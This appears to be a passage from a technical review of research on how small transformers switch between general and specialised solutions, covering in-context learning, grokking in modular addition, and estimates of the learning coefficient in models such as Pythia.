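Small transformers can also show the opposite of grokking. When trained on a fixed list of tasks, they often learn a general method first and later replace it with one specialised to those tasks. More data therefore favours the specialised solution when the set of tasks is fixed, contrary to what the claim about optimizers suggests.

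These experiments study in-context learning, in which a trained network works out a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. The general methods involved are standard statistical procedures, not internal search. The experiments therefore test whether more data favours general methods, but not whether search in particular would do better.

### Transient ridge regression

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters to do linear regression from examples. Each training sequence contains 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight random numbers and

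y = t · x + noise

The task is a hidden vector t, also eight numbers long, that stays the same throughout a sequence. The network has to predict each y from the pairs before it. Before training, the researchers drew M tasks from a Gaussian distribution, and every training sequence uses one of them.

One way to predict y is ridge regression, which estimates t by least squares with a penalty on large values:

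t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY

Here X and Y hold the inputs and outputs seen so far in the sequence, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Ridge regression does not use the list of tasks, so it works just as well on tasks that were never in training.

The specialised alternative takes a weighted average of the M known tasks. Each task's weight is proportional to e^(−E/2σ²), where E is the sum of the squared errors the task would have made on the pairs so far. With two known tasks, a single pair is usually enough to tell which one applies, whereas ridge regression needs about eight pairs to estimate eight unknown numbers. The specialised predictor has the lower loss for every finite M, but its advantage shrinks as M grows.

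Each run lasted 150,000 steps of 1,024 sequences, or 153.6 million sequences in total. To see which method a network was using, Carroll and colleagues tested it throughout training on newly drawn tasks, where ridge regression does well and the specialised predictor does badly. The outcome depended on M:

| Tasks in training (M) | Course of training |
|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Specialised almost directly |
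| 16 to 128 | Approached ridge regression, then specialised |
| 182 and 256 | Approached ridge regression, then ended between the two |
| 362 or more | Approached ridge regression and stayed there |

The second row shows what Carroll and colleagues call transient ridge. The boundary between the second row and the last is the task-diversity threshold, which Raventós and colleagues reported in 2023. Longer task lists also delayed the turn away from ridge regression. Loss on new tasks was lowest after 2,570 steps with 16 tasks, 14,700 with 128 and 29,700 with 256.

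In a second analysis, Carroll and colleagues compared the networks' predictions on one task that appeared in every list, and looked for the directions in which these predictions varied most across all networks and all stages of training. The second most important direction matched the difference between ridge regression and the specialised predictor, although the method used neither predictor as an input. As M rose towards the threshold, the path of training bent further towards ridge regression. Such an analysis can produce curved paths even from random drift, so Carroll and colleagues trust the pattern only because it agrees with the loss on new tasks.

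### A topic model with a calculable crossover

The regression experiment shows that a switch happens, but nobody could have predicted how much data it would take. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, chose a simpler task for which they could calculate the amount.

The data come from a random topic model with D topics and a vocabulary of K words. Each topic is a list of K word probabilities, drawn uniformly at random and then fixed. Each document consists of T words drawn independently from one randomly chosen topic. The training set has N documents, and the network has to predict each word from the words before it.

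The general solution is to count. After t words, it gives a word that has appeared c times the probability

(c + 1)/(t + K)

With a vocabulary of 32, a word that makes up three of the first ten words gets a probability of 4/42, or about 10%. This rule works on any topic, including new ones. The specialised solution stores the word probabilities of all D topics, identifies a document's topic, and predicts from that topic's probabilities. It needs only about log D words to recognise the topic, or about six for 512 topics. Earlier studies called this predictor "memorising". Cagnetta and Christensen consider the label misleading because the network stores the topics, not the training documents, and can handle new documents on those topics.

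To learn the topics, a network has to estimate D(K − 1) numbers. Cagnetta and Christensen consider an ideal Bayesian learner that knows D and K but not the topics themselves. For large N, the information that N documents give about the topics grows as ½D(K − 1) log N. The learner's excess loss on the next document is exactly the further information which that document provides, and this is the increase in the total from N documents to N + 1, or about D(K − 1)/(2N). Dividing by the T words in the document gives

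excess loss per word ≈ D(K − 1)/(2NT) ≈ DK/(2NT)

The same law also follows from a more intuitive argument. Estimating K − 1 free probabilities from m words adds about (K − 1)/(2m) nats of loss per prediction, and each topic supplies about NT/D of the training words, so m is about NT/D. The law is also Watanabe's λ/n rule for a model with no degeneracy, with λ = D(K − 1)/2 and n counting documents. Specialisation sets in when the ratio NT/DK, the number of training words per probability to be learned, is around one.

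The counting rule is cheaper to learn. It belongs to a family of linear maps from K word counts to K predictions, which have about K² adjustable numbers between them, so the cost of estimating it is about K²/(2NT) nats per word. The rule becomes worthwhile once this cost falls below its gain over uniform guessing, written G. That happens at

NT ≈ K²/(2G)

The number of topics does not appear in this expression. If D is well above K/(2G), the counting rule becomes available before the specialised solution does, and for a time the network generalises to new topics.

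Cagnetta and Christensen trained one case with K = 32, D = 512 and T = 128. Here G is about 0.23 nats per word, so the counting rule should appear at about 2,200 training words, or 17 documents. Specialisation should start near DK = 16,384 words, or 128 documents. More than three quarters of the topics have not yet appeared in training at that point, so specialisation would only be beginning. With fewer than about 70 topics, the counting rule would not appear at any training size.

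To test the theory, Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-block transformers on corpora of many sizes. They went through each corpus repeatedly and kept the version of the network with the lowest loss on held-out documents. This design separates the amount of data from the length of training, so the result doesn't rely on the assumption that later training steps resemble larger samples.

The results matched the theory without any fitted parameters. When plotted against NT/DK, the curves of loss on the training topics coincided for different vocabularies, numbers of topics and document lengths, and the excess loss fell as 1/(NT), as predicted. Loss on new topics first fell at a point that did not depend on D, then rose steeply near NT = DK. With only 32 topics and a vocabulary of 64, a trained network did worse on new topics than uniform guessing. Classical methods that recover topics from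 the frequencies of word pairs or longer combinations need data that grows as D², so gradient descent used the data fairly efficiently here.

Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a network will inevitably lose the general solution as the corpus grows, unless its parameters or training budget are limited. They chose the network's width and training settings separately for each corpus so that the network would not be the bottleneck. Their conclusion also assumes that the number of topics, D, stays fixed. If D doubled along with the number of documents, NT/DK would not change, and a network in the general window could stay there.

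This example also tests the free-energy formula. The specialised predictor's advantage is about 0.13 nats per word, or 16 nats per document. If the specialised solution has λ = D(K − 1)/2, which is 7,936, and the counting rule's λ is half its number of adjustable parameters, or about 530, the formula's two leading terms put the crossover at about 3,800 documents. That is 30 times the 128 at which specialisation begins. By 3,800 documents, the law DK/(2NT) leaves an excess of less than 0.02 nats per word, so the network would already have nearly finished specialising. The formula predicts the switch too late because each document constrains only its own topic, as with the separate heuristics in the additive model. Without the lower-order terms, the formula predicts the direction of the switch correctly but its timing poorly.

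### Why the general solution comes first

Carroll and colleagues use the tradeoff between loss and λ to explain why networks learn the general solution at all when the specialised one is more accurate. For intermediate M, they expect ridge regression to have the higher loss but the lower λ, so that it has the higher posterior probability only at first.

They tested this by estimating the LLC of the fully trained networks. Above the threshold, the estimates settled at a common value, which they take to be the λ of ridge regression. At lower M, where the networks had specialised, the estimate rose with M and, as the explanation requires, crossed the ridge value at around the number of tasks where the transient phase first appears.

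But the estimates for specialised networks stopped rising above M = 32, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected, because storing 128 tasks should take more precisely set weights than storing 32. They suggest that the trained networks may only partly implement the specialised predictor. The measurement could also be responsible. The sampling used an effective sample size of 30, because larger values made it unstable or impractically slow. At that setting, completely erasing one task from a network that stores more than a few dozen would raise its total loss by only about one unit, so additional tasks might barely affect the estimate.

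LLC estimates during training give mixed support. For some of the smaller values of M in the transient range, the LLC jumped at about the time the network started to leave ridge regression, as one would expect when a simple solution gives way to a complex one. For larger values, the jump was faint or missing. The LLC also fell late in training in all the networks, which could have hidden the jump.

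Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reached a similar tradeoff by another route and fitted it to data. They studied three kinds of task: linear regression, a classification task, and drawing balls from urns, which is the random topic model under another name. They treat the network's predictions as a weighted average of a general and a specialised predictor, with weights set by

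log odds for the specialised solution = γ s^(1−α) ΔL − ΔS

Here s is the number of training steps, ΔL is the specialised predictor's advantage in average loss, and ΔS is its additional complexity penalty. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data needed to run each predictor and raising the compressed size to a power β. The exponent α accounts for networks learning less from each sample than an ideal Bayesian learner would. They fitted α, β and γ to the networks' behaviour, using 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks for each of 72 experimental settings.

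The formula fits the networks' predictions very well, accounting for 97% of their variation on average in regression and reaching a mean agreement of 0.92 in classification. But it needed a correction in three classification settings, where the compression measure made the general predictor look too simple, so Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of its code by five.

The penalty ΔS stays constant during training, so in the free-energy formula it would belong with the constant term C, not λ log n. The successful fit is therefore good evidence that networks trade accuracy against some form of simplicity, but not that λ is the right measure of simplicity. The experiment probably couldn't distinguish a constant penalty from one that grows with log n, because a logarithm grows by only two thirds between 1,000 and 100,000 steps, and the fitted exponents could absorb most of that.

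According to this formula, the time until a network specialises grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty would quadruple the time even if the loss advantage stayed the same, and the loss advantage shrinks as tasks are added. The networks trained on balls and urns followed this prediction, except that the last two switches came later.

Cagnetta and Christensen, however, found that on essentially the same task the data needed for specialisation grow only in proportion to the number of topics. Differences in training may explain the different results. Cagnetta and Christensen trained their networks on each corpus many times and stopped at the best point, while Wurgaft and colleagues used new sequences at every step and a limited number of steps. If so, single-pass training would keep a network in its general phase for longer than the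 DK law suggests, although the network would still eventually switch in the same direction.

In both accounts, as in that of Carroll and colleagues, networks start with the general solution because it is simpler or easier to estimate. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, give more weight to speed. They train transformers on sequences from a fixed list of Markov chains, random processes with ten possible states in which the next state depends only on the current one. The general solution is to look back for earlier occurrences of the current state and predict whatever usually followed them. The specialised solution is to recognise which chain produced the sequence and recall its transition probabilities.

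Gibson and colleagues found that a two-layer transformer implements the general and specialised solutions with different circuits. The general solution uses an induction head, a pair of attention layers that finds earlier matches and copies what came next. In the specialised circuit, the network condenses the whole sequence into a vector that identifies the chain, and a later layer turns this vector into predictions. When the researchers inserted the vector from one sequence into the network's processing of another, the network predicted according to the first sequence's chain.

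The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer as the number of chains grows. The two take about equally long at 94 chains. Of 64 networks trained with that many chains from different random starting points, some formed an induction head early and nearly all the others never did. Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race in which the first circuit to become useful takes over the prediction, which weakens the gradient that would build the other.

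Two further experiments changed how fast the network learned the induction head relative to how fast it memorised the chains. Slowing the learning of the induction head roughly doubled the number of chains needed for it to appear. Giving the network the identity of each chain, which speeds up memorising, raised that number about tenfold.

A purely Bayesian explanation has trouble with the first of these interventions, which changed only how quickly certain weights moved during training. The loss and λ of every setting of the weights stayed the same, so the posterior would have been identical. Yet networks with the same data and architecture now memorised where they would previously have generalised. Speed seems to matter less for which solution the network ends up with. With between 94 and several thousand chains, networks that had formed an induction head still replaced it with the specialised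 circuit. How quickly each solution is learned determines whether the general one appears during training, and the specialised solution's lower loss can explain why it eventually replaces the general one.

### Why the general solution sometimes stays

According to the free-energy formula, the specialised solution should eventually replace the general one for any finite list of tasks. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their networks trained on 362 or more tasks did not show this.

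They consider several explanations and do not settle on one. One is that the network may lack the capacity to implement a specialised predictor good enough to beat ridge regression. Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, which supports this. But 362 tasks of eight numbers each total only 2,896 numbers, and the network has 2.65 million parameters, so storage alone is unlikely to be the problem. The network could still have difficulty using the stored tasks to weigh the evidence in a sequence.

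Training might also have been too short, but near the threshold the networks came closest to ridge regression about a fifth of the way through training, which left plenty of time for a switch. The networks may instead lose the ability to change. The threshold roughly coincides with the late drop in LLC, and earlier work on similar transformers found that many weights collapse towards zero at this stage. Finally, training may follow different rules from Bayesian learning.

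Wurgaft and colleagues doubt that the networks settle permanently on the general solution. Raventós and colleagues had said that, above the threshold, a transformer only gets closer to the general predictor as training continues. Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the regression experiment with 256 and 512 tasks and measured the network's distance to both predictors. It was approaching both, but the specialised one faster. Their formula implies that the network would eventually end up closer to the specialised predictor, though this could take an extremely long time when the two predictors give nearly the same outputs.

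The learning rate may also be part of the answer. With a constant rate, the networks of Wurgaft and colleagues tended to level off before they had fully specialised. Lowering the rate during training often brought them closer to the Bayesian prediction. This would make sense if training noise sets the effective sample size, because a constant learning rate would then hold that size roughly fixed. Carroll and colleagues kept their learning rate constant for the last two thirds of training, which may be part of the reason their networks stayed with ridge regression. This is only a possibility, because the effect was fragile. In regression, a run that raised the learning rate gradually over the first 500 steps specialised as predicted, but one that did so over 5,000 steps did not.

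Evidence from the Markov chain experiment points to a real limit on capacity. Gibson and colleagues measured how long the general solution lasted before the network's training loss fell below what that solution can achieve. This time grew roughly as the inverse square of the distance between the number of chains and a limit of about 7,000. By that rule, the general solution would last 25 times as long with 6,300 chains as with 3,500. Beyond the limit, the network should keep it indefinitely. The 7,000 figure is extrapolated, but a separate estimate, based on the share of chains that the networks memorised, gave a similar limit of about 5,000.

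Seven thousand chains contain 630,000 free transition probabilities, so a limit of this kind is much more plausible here than with 362 regression tasks. Gibson and colleagues used a stripped-down version of the specialised circuit to trace the bottleneck mainly to the layers that convert the identifying vector into predictions. Removing one hidden layer there lowered the limit by a factor of ten.

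On this evidence, a network that is too small to specialise can keep the general solution permanently, an exception that Cagnetta and Christensen allow for. The disagreement is over networks with enough capacity to specialise. Cagnetta and Christensen's theory and the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues both imply that such a network will specialise if it gets enough data and training, whereas Carroll and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent ever makes the switch.

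Wurgaft and colleagues found that, at some numbers of tasks, wider networks specialised while narrower ones still generalised. The researchers' fitted complexity penalty also fell as width increased. A developer who trained a larger network on more data from the same list of tasks should therefore expect more specialisation. To keep the general solution, the developer would have to add new tasks faster than the network becomes able to learn each one individually.

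## Experiments in which the simpler of two equally accurate solutions wins

Supporting the claim about optimizers requires a case, unlike the regression and topic experiments, in which the simpler of two equally accurate solutions replaces the other. Grokking is the best-known candidate.

### Grokking in modular addition

Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in small transformers trained on tables of arithmetic. The standard task is addition modulo a prime p. With p = 53, for example, 50 + 10 gives 7. There are 2,809 pairs of numbers to add. In a typical experiment, the network trains on a random 40% of them, about 1,120 pairs, and goes over them thousands of times. It soon gets the training pairs right but does badly on the rest. Much later, it starts to get the rest right too.

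The network first memorizes answers to particular pairs. It later learns a rule that places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles, so sums wrap around at 53. Trained networks do this in several variants. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that they all implement one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The rule is a fixed calculation with no internal search.

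Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that the general circuit is slower to learn than the memorising one but more efficient, meaning that it gives the right answer a higher score for the same total size of weights. Weight decay therefore gradually shifts the network towards the general circuit. Memorising becomes less efficient with each extra training example, but the general circuit does not, so there should be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues used this theory to predict two new effects, then demonstrated both. A network that has grokked can fall back to low test accuracy if it continues training on too small a dataset ("ungrokking"), and a network trained near the critical size may become only partly general ("semi-grokking").

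The long delay in a grokking run is the time gradient descent takes to reach a solution that may have had higher posterior probability all along. It is not a crossover in the sense of the free-energy formula, because the run uses one fixed dataset. To see a crossover, experimenters have to vary the number of distinct training pairs.

Even very long training does not guarantee the switch. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a single run of 1.5 million steps on simple arithmetic. Accuracy levelled off near 98% on familiar sums but stayed at zero on a withheld combination of 5 and 7.

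### Learning coefficients of the two solutions

If degeneracy explains grokking, the rule should have a lower λ than the memorised answers. Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) compared the two in *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*. For networks that had learned addition modulo p, the estimated λ was about 8p. They then replaced addition with a random table of answers, which networks could only memorise, and the estimate was roughly 0.8p² plus a constant. The networks trained on 80% of the table's p² entries, so λ grew by about one for each memorised pair. At p = 25, these formulas give 200 for addition and 500, before adding the constant, for the random table.

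This is the clearest evidence that a general mechanism can be more degenerate than a large store of separate answers. The evidence is indirect because the two kinds of network had learned different tables. The quadratic law also fitted less well above p = 25.

In the same study, networks trained with p = 53 contained between four and seven separate circuits for the same rule, yet their λ estimates were within about 10% of one another. We would expect this if backup components add little to λ, as in the toy loss u²v². Redundancy might similarly keep λ low for a set of overlapping heuristics.

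Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tracked λ during grokking in *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, the current version of the basin-selection study. They used a two-layer network with quadratic activations. In the main example, with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, the estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell as the network began to generalise, while training accuracy stayed flat. Panickssery and Vaintrob had seen a similar link between λ and test loss, but a commenter could not find the start of generalisation in their curves and suspected that falling training loss explained the change in λ. A fall in λ at constant training accuracy is harder to attribute to falling training loss.

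Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for λ, but these do not establish that the rule is simpler. With K hidden units, the memorising solution has a λ between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK, which here means between about 2,800 and 27,000. The general solution has

λ = ½K_eff(3p − 1)

where K_eff is the number of hidden units it uses. That comes to 79 per unit, or about 81,000 if it uses all 1,024. The general solution is certain to have the lower λ only if it uses 35 units or fewer, and certain to have the higher one if it uses more than 343. The final estimates grew in proportion to the network's width, which suggests that wide networks don't leave the extra units idle. (Such growth also fits the mean-field account, in which every neuron makes an equal contribution to the free energy.) The two formulas are not strictly comparable, because the one for memorising holds the first layer's weights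 fixed and so ignores any constraint on them.

The claim that the rule has a lower λ therefore depends on the measurements. These are reliable only for relative comparisons, because changing the sampler's settings changed the estimate for the same network by orders of magnitude. Cullen and colleagues kept the settings fixed for this reason.

They also found that higher learning rates shortened the delay before generalisation and lowered the peak in λ, which they interpreted as training avoiding the sharper, high-λ regions. But a higher learning rate should also lower the effective sample size, which would weaken the Bayesian preference for a low λ at equal loss. The delay may be shorter simply because the network moves faster. A higher learning rate can even work against generalisation. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) finds that general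 and memorising solutions can coexist near the critical dataset size, where a low learning rate tends to lead to the general solution and a high rate to the memorising one.

### Lakkapragada's tests

To model when switches between solutions happen, Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, borrowed an equation from chemistry in which reaction rates depend exponentially on energy. The hypothesis was that the logarithm of the time between memorising and grokking varies linearly with the change in free energy.

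Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. Among these, the time to grok varied with the change in free energy. Lakkapragada considers the slope consistent with the hypothesis, but the fit was poor. In a second test, on 60 runs of the toy model of superposition, the slope had the opposite sign. It changed sign again under a different method of detecting transitions, so Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

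The weak results are not strong evidence against the free-energy formula, because the hypothesis claims more than the formula does. In the chemical equation, the rate depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference between the states. Lakkapragada had no way to measure the barriers and lists finding one as future work. The paper also counts a falling line as a success, although its equation as written, with a positive temperature, implies a rising one.

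Lakkapragada also tested the λ estimates on models whose true λ is known. For linear networks that pass 100 inputs through a bottleneck of width r, theory gives λ = 100r − 0.5r². The curve fitted to the estimates had leading terms of 87.3r − 0.43r², which is fairly close to the theory.

For ordinary polynomials, the estimates fell below the expected value of about half the degree, probably because some coefficients have too little effect to detect. If x is at most 0.5, then x¹⁰⁰ is at most 8×10⁻³¹, and no realistic amount of data would constrain its coefficient. The tanh network that had to output zero showed the same effect. Lakkapragada suggests instead that restricting the inputs to a short interval lets different coefficients produce the same function, but this cannot be the full explanation because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval.

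Lakkapragada reports in a footnote that, on a task of fitting sine waves, a wide network meant to memorise had a lower λ than a compact model built from sine waves, contrary to the usual expectation. The two models had different architectures, so they were not competing within one posterior, but the result shows that memorising does not always mean a high λ.

### Changing the data to change the algorithm

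The experiment in *Patterning* is closer to a direct intervention on λ. Its task comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). A small transformer reads a sequence of up to 40 brackets and decides whether it is correctly formed. It can check that every bracket closes in the right order, a rule called Nested, or only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones, a rule called Equal-Count.

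The two rules, Equal-Count and Nested, disagree on sequences such as ))((, which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, but in the wrong order. The training set leaves out all such sequences, so either rule classifies every training example correctly. When tested on the omitted sequences, a network that accepts them has learned Equal-Count and scores near zero, while one that rejects them has learned Nested and scores near one.

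The researchers wanted to choose the rule by making the other one more complex. They took networks that had learned each rule and measured how giving more weight to a training sequence would change each network's λ. This sensitivity is called a susceptibility. Two kinds of sequence stood out:

- "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in (()))). They were expected to raise λ for Nested.
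- "Almost equal" sequences have two brackets too many of one kind, and closing brackets tend to run ahead of opening ones. They were expected to raise λ for Equal-Count.

The original training set had 200,000 sequences, half of them correct, and each network trained on it for five passes. For each new version, the researchers replaced some of the incorrect sequences with many copies of one of these two kinds. They trained 100 networks on each version, using ten random starting points and ten orderings of the data.

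| Training data | Average score on the omitted sequences | Effect on λ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | – |
| More "almost nested" | 0.004 | Rose for Nested, barely changed for Equal-Count |
| More "almost equal" | 0.497 | Fell for both, more for Nested |

Adding "almost nested" sequences had the intended effect in all 100 networks, which learned Equal-Count. Adding "almost equal" sequences raised the average score by 19 points, but many networks still learned Equal-Count. With these sequences, λ was supposed to rise for Equal-Count but instead fell for both rules, though the gap still shifted in favour of Nested. *Patterning* suggests that the change to the data was too large for a method based on very small changes.

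The interventions shifted the networks in the predicted directions, even though they used only examples on which both rules agree. But there is a simpler explanation that does not involve λ. Each kind of example could speed up the learning of one rule early in training, before either rule reaches zero loss. An "almost nested" sequence looks correct until the last two brackets, so counting is a good way to catch it. An "almost equal" sequence is nearly balanced but badly out of order, so checking the order works better.

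The results on the original data are also hard to explain if the posterior determines which rule a network learns. If an average score of 0.310 means that about 31% of networks learned Nested, the odds against it correspond to a free-energy difference of only 0.8 nats. With 200,000 samples, a gap of 0.07 in λ would produce that difference. A larger gap should have led nearly all the networks to learn the same rule, unless the constant terms cancelled it. Random initialization and data order probably had a large influence on which rule each network learned.

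A preference for simplicity also does not necessarily favour the rule a developer wants. Most networks trained on the original data learned Equal-Count, which gives the wrong answer on every omitted sequence.

### What plays the part of the fixed cost

These experiments resemble the equal-loss case, in which a fixed penalty C at first keeps the posterior from favoring the more degenerate solution. In grokking, the most visible obstacle is that the general circuit takes longer to learn. This delay can't be C, because the posterior doesn't include training time.

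The number of training pairs is a better analogy. The rule has the same complexity however many pairs there are, while memorising adds about one unit of λ per pair. Panickssery and Vaintrob's figures imply that the two would have equal λ at about 8p pairs. For p = 53 this is 424 pairs, or 15% of the table, well below the 40% used in the grokking experiments. The estimate is rough, but more data should help the rule because each new pair makes memorising more complex.

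These experiments are good evidence for the part of the claim captured by the additive model, which has a break-even number of distinct tasks. They don't show the log n term slowly overcoming a constant, because they don't measure C, and nobody has shown one rule replacing the other in the bracket task as data grow.

### Whether ties occur when each token is seen once

In grokking experiments, memorising answers is as accurate on the training data as learning the rule only because the network sees the same pairs repeatedly. If every training example were a new sum of two 20-digit numbers, stored answers would not help with the next example, and the rule would be more accurate as soon as it worked.

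Two solutions can still tie in single-pass training if the same short problems recur often enough for stored answers to suffice. They can also tie, as in the bracket task, if the data never contain a case on which they disagree. In a large and varied corpus, even rare counterexamples can break this second kind of tie. Suppose one bracket sequence in a million distinguished the two rules, and Equal-Count's loss on it were 5 nats higher than Nested's. Even if Equal-Count's λ were lower by 5, the formula's leading terms would favour Nested after about 17 million sequences, only 17 of them counterexamples. Exact ties are therefore most likely to persist between solutions that differ only in situations the training data never cover.

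*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) reports something like grokking in a real pretraining run. The study used ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained on nearly all its data only once. It counted a training sample as memorised once the sample's loss was low and stayed close to its final value. Performance on related benchmark questions often improved only later, at different times for different groups of data. Meanwhile, the model began to route different samples through more similar sequences of experts, the parts of the network that it switches on for each token.

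More sharing at constant loss could reflect a move to a simpler mechanism. But Li and colleagues did not measure λ, and they say that "memorised" here does not imply overfitting or repeated exposure. The loss was flat only on the selected samples. The model was still learning from others, and the falling loss on those could have caused the reorganisation.

Repeated data may become more common in frontier training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that grokking could matter more as developers run out of high-quality human text, since training longer on the same data might still produce general solutions. More repetition would make frontier training more like these experiments, though a few extra passes over trillions of tokens would still be far from thousands of passes over 1,120 sums.

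## Measurements of the learning coefficient in language models

If pretraining replaces a set of heuristics with a simpler mechanism, some estimate of the learning coefficient λ ought to fall while the loss stays level. Researchers have estimated λ over the course of training for language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Nearly all of these estimates come from one method, so their meaning depends on how well that method works.

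### How the estimator works

The estimator starts from the trained weights w* and wanders around them. Each step moves the weights slightly down the gradient of the loss on a random batch, pulls them back a little towards w*, and adds random noise. After a hundred or more steps, the researcher averages the loss over the places visited, subtracts the loss at w*, and multiplies the rise by nβ:

estimate of λ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at w*)

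In principle, the walk visits each setting w with probability proportional to

e^(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The first term is the posterior, softened by the inverse temperature β. The second term keeps the walk local, with strength γ.

The loss w₁² + w₂² shows why this gives λ. Without the pull, the average rise in loss is exactly 1/(nβ), so the estimate is 1 at every temperature. The estimate is 1/2 for the valley w₁², where the rise is half as large, and 1/4 for w₁⁴.

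The two settings matter more when directions differ in stiffness. If moving a weight by w raises the loss by hw²/2, that direction adds

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

to the estimate. It counts for nearly its full 1/2 only when nβh is much larger than γ. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300 for language models. In this idealised case, a direction with h = 10 would then count for 1/4, and one with h = 0.1 for only 0.005.

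In theory, the inverse temperature β should be 1/log n, which for a billion sequences would make nβ about 48 million. Urdshals and colleagues could not get stable estimates at that temperature. Their estimates, made at a higher temperature, therefore mostly reflect the stiffest directions, whereas λ log n at frontier scale would also include many soft ones.

Random batches make the method practical to run but remove the formal guarantee that the walk samples the right distribution. Furman and Lau checked it against a slower method that uses the whole dataset at every step. In small ReLU networks with 20 neurons per hidden layer, the two agreed almost exactly for datasets of 100 to 100,000 points. These tests, and the ones on deep linear networks, started from weights that reproduce the data-generating function exactly. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining is not at a minimum, so the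 walk can find a lower loss than it started with, and the estimate can be negative.

Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer. Urdshals and colleagues estimate values in the hundreds for models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and call these values unrealistic. They therefore compare only checkpoints of the same model under the same settings, and assume that any distortion affects the estimates equally throughout training. This is the usual practice, and it is why researchers trust how LLC estimates change during training more than their absolute values.

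### Early work on small transformers

The first LLC curves for language models came from two-layer transformers. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the curve to divide training into stages and matched the stages to what the network was learning, such as common word pairs at first and induction heads later. The estimated LLC rose in most stages as the loss fell, but in some stages both fell. Those stages are not examples of the equal-loss case, because the lower loss alone could explain the change.

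In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) measured the learning coefficient of one attention head at a time by varying its weights and holding the rest of the network fixed. The heads' coefficients mostly rose early in training and then separated according to the heads' roles, a pattern that would not be visible in a single curve for the whole network.

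### Compressing the Pythia models

Pythia is a family of open language models, all trained on the same text in the same order, with checkpoints released from throughout training. Urdshals and colleagues used these checkpoints to compare the LLC with how coarsely the weights can be stored before the model's performance degrades badly. They could measure this second quantity without the sampler.

They rounded every weight to a grid of evenly spaced values and looked for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 nats. The theory suggests a link, because a degenerate solution sits in a larger region of good weights and should survive more rounding. A rough argument from volumes gives

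bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

where d is the number of parameters and ε is the tolerated rise in loss.

The checkpoints with higher LLC estimates did need finer grids. Over part of training, a straight line through the points accounted for at least 98% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98). Urdshals and colleagues left some checkpoints out of each fit and excluded all those after step 90,000 because the original training runs seemed unstable there.

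The fit supports the formula less directly than it might seem. The formula predicts a straight line between λ and the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of grid intervals, but the fitted lines use the number of intervals itself. The sizes don't match either. With λ = 300, d = 6.9 billion and ε = 0.5, the formula gives about 4 × 10⁻⁸ bits per weight, while even a grid with only two values needs one bit. Both quantities also rise with training, and any two smooth rising curves would correlate well. The agreement is good evidence that the estimate tracks some kind of sensitivity to changes in the weights, but weak evidence that this quantity is λ.

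Other ways of damaging the models gave similar but less consistent results. Models with higher estimates mostly tolerated less compression when the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of thinner ones, although the 6.9-billion-parameter model levelled off late in training. Models with higher estimates also mostly tolerated less random noise when the noise was proportional to each weight. The pattern was less clear with noise of a fixed size, probably because the weights change size during training. Removing attention heads gave curves too ragged to compare.

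In every model above 70 million parameters, the LLC estimate rose smoothly as training went on.

### How far the sampler moves the weights

The estimator is supposed to explore the neighbourhood of the trained weights. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, checked whether it does so in Pythia-1B. They ran it on five components and on the full model, at four checkpoints each, and measured how far the weights had moved by the end of each run.

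With the settings from their own sweep of the whole training run, the typical displacement was 4.8 times the typical size of a weight. With the standard software library's settings, it was 3.0 or 6.9 times, depending on the step size. None of these walks ended in the region where the model still made nearly the same predictions. In the final full model, the loss on closing brackets averaged 10.6 nats during the walk under the sweep's settings, compared with 1.4 at the start. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens would give a loss of 10.8 nats, so the walk was mostly measuring a model that no longer made useful predictions.

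The noise was responsible, because the push from the loss gradient in the sweep was typically about 100,000 times smaller than the noise at each step. The standard settings made the gradient stronger, but at the smaller step size the walk then improved the model on the bracket data, so in most cases the average loss fell below its starting value and the estimate was negative. Increasing γ until the weights stayed close did not help either, because the pull then overwhelmed the gradient and the walk no longer depended on the loss.

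If the walk always ends near the same high loss, the estimate rises whenever the model improves. For example, a walk that ends at 10 nats raises the loss by 6 if the model starts at 4, and by 8 if it starts at 2. In the sweep by Ji and colleagues, the full-model estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the model's own loss across the 154 checkpoints. Much of this correlation came from early training. After step 2,000, assuming that the walk always ended at the same loss explained 18% of the variation on one version of the task and 49% on the other.

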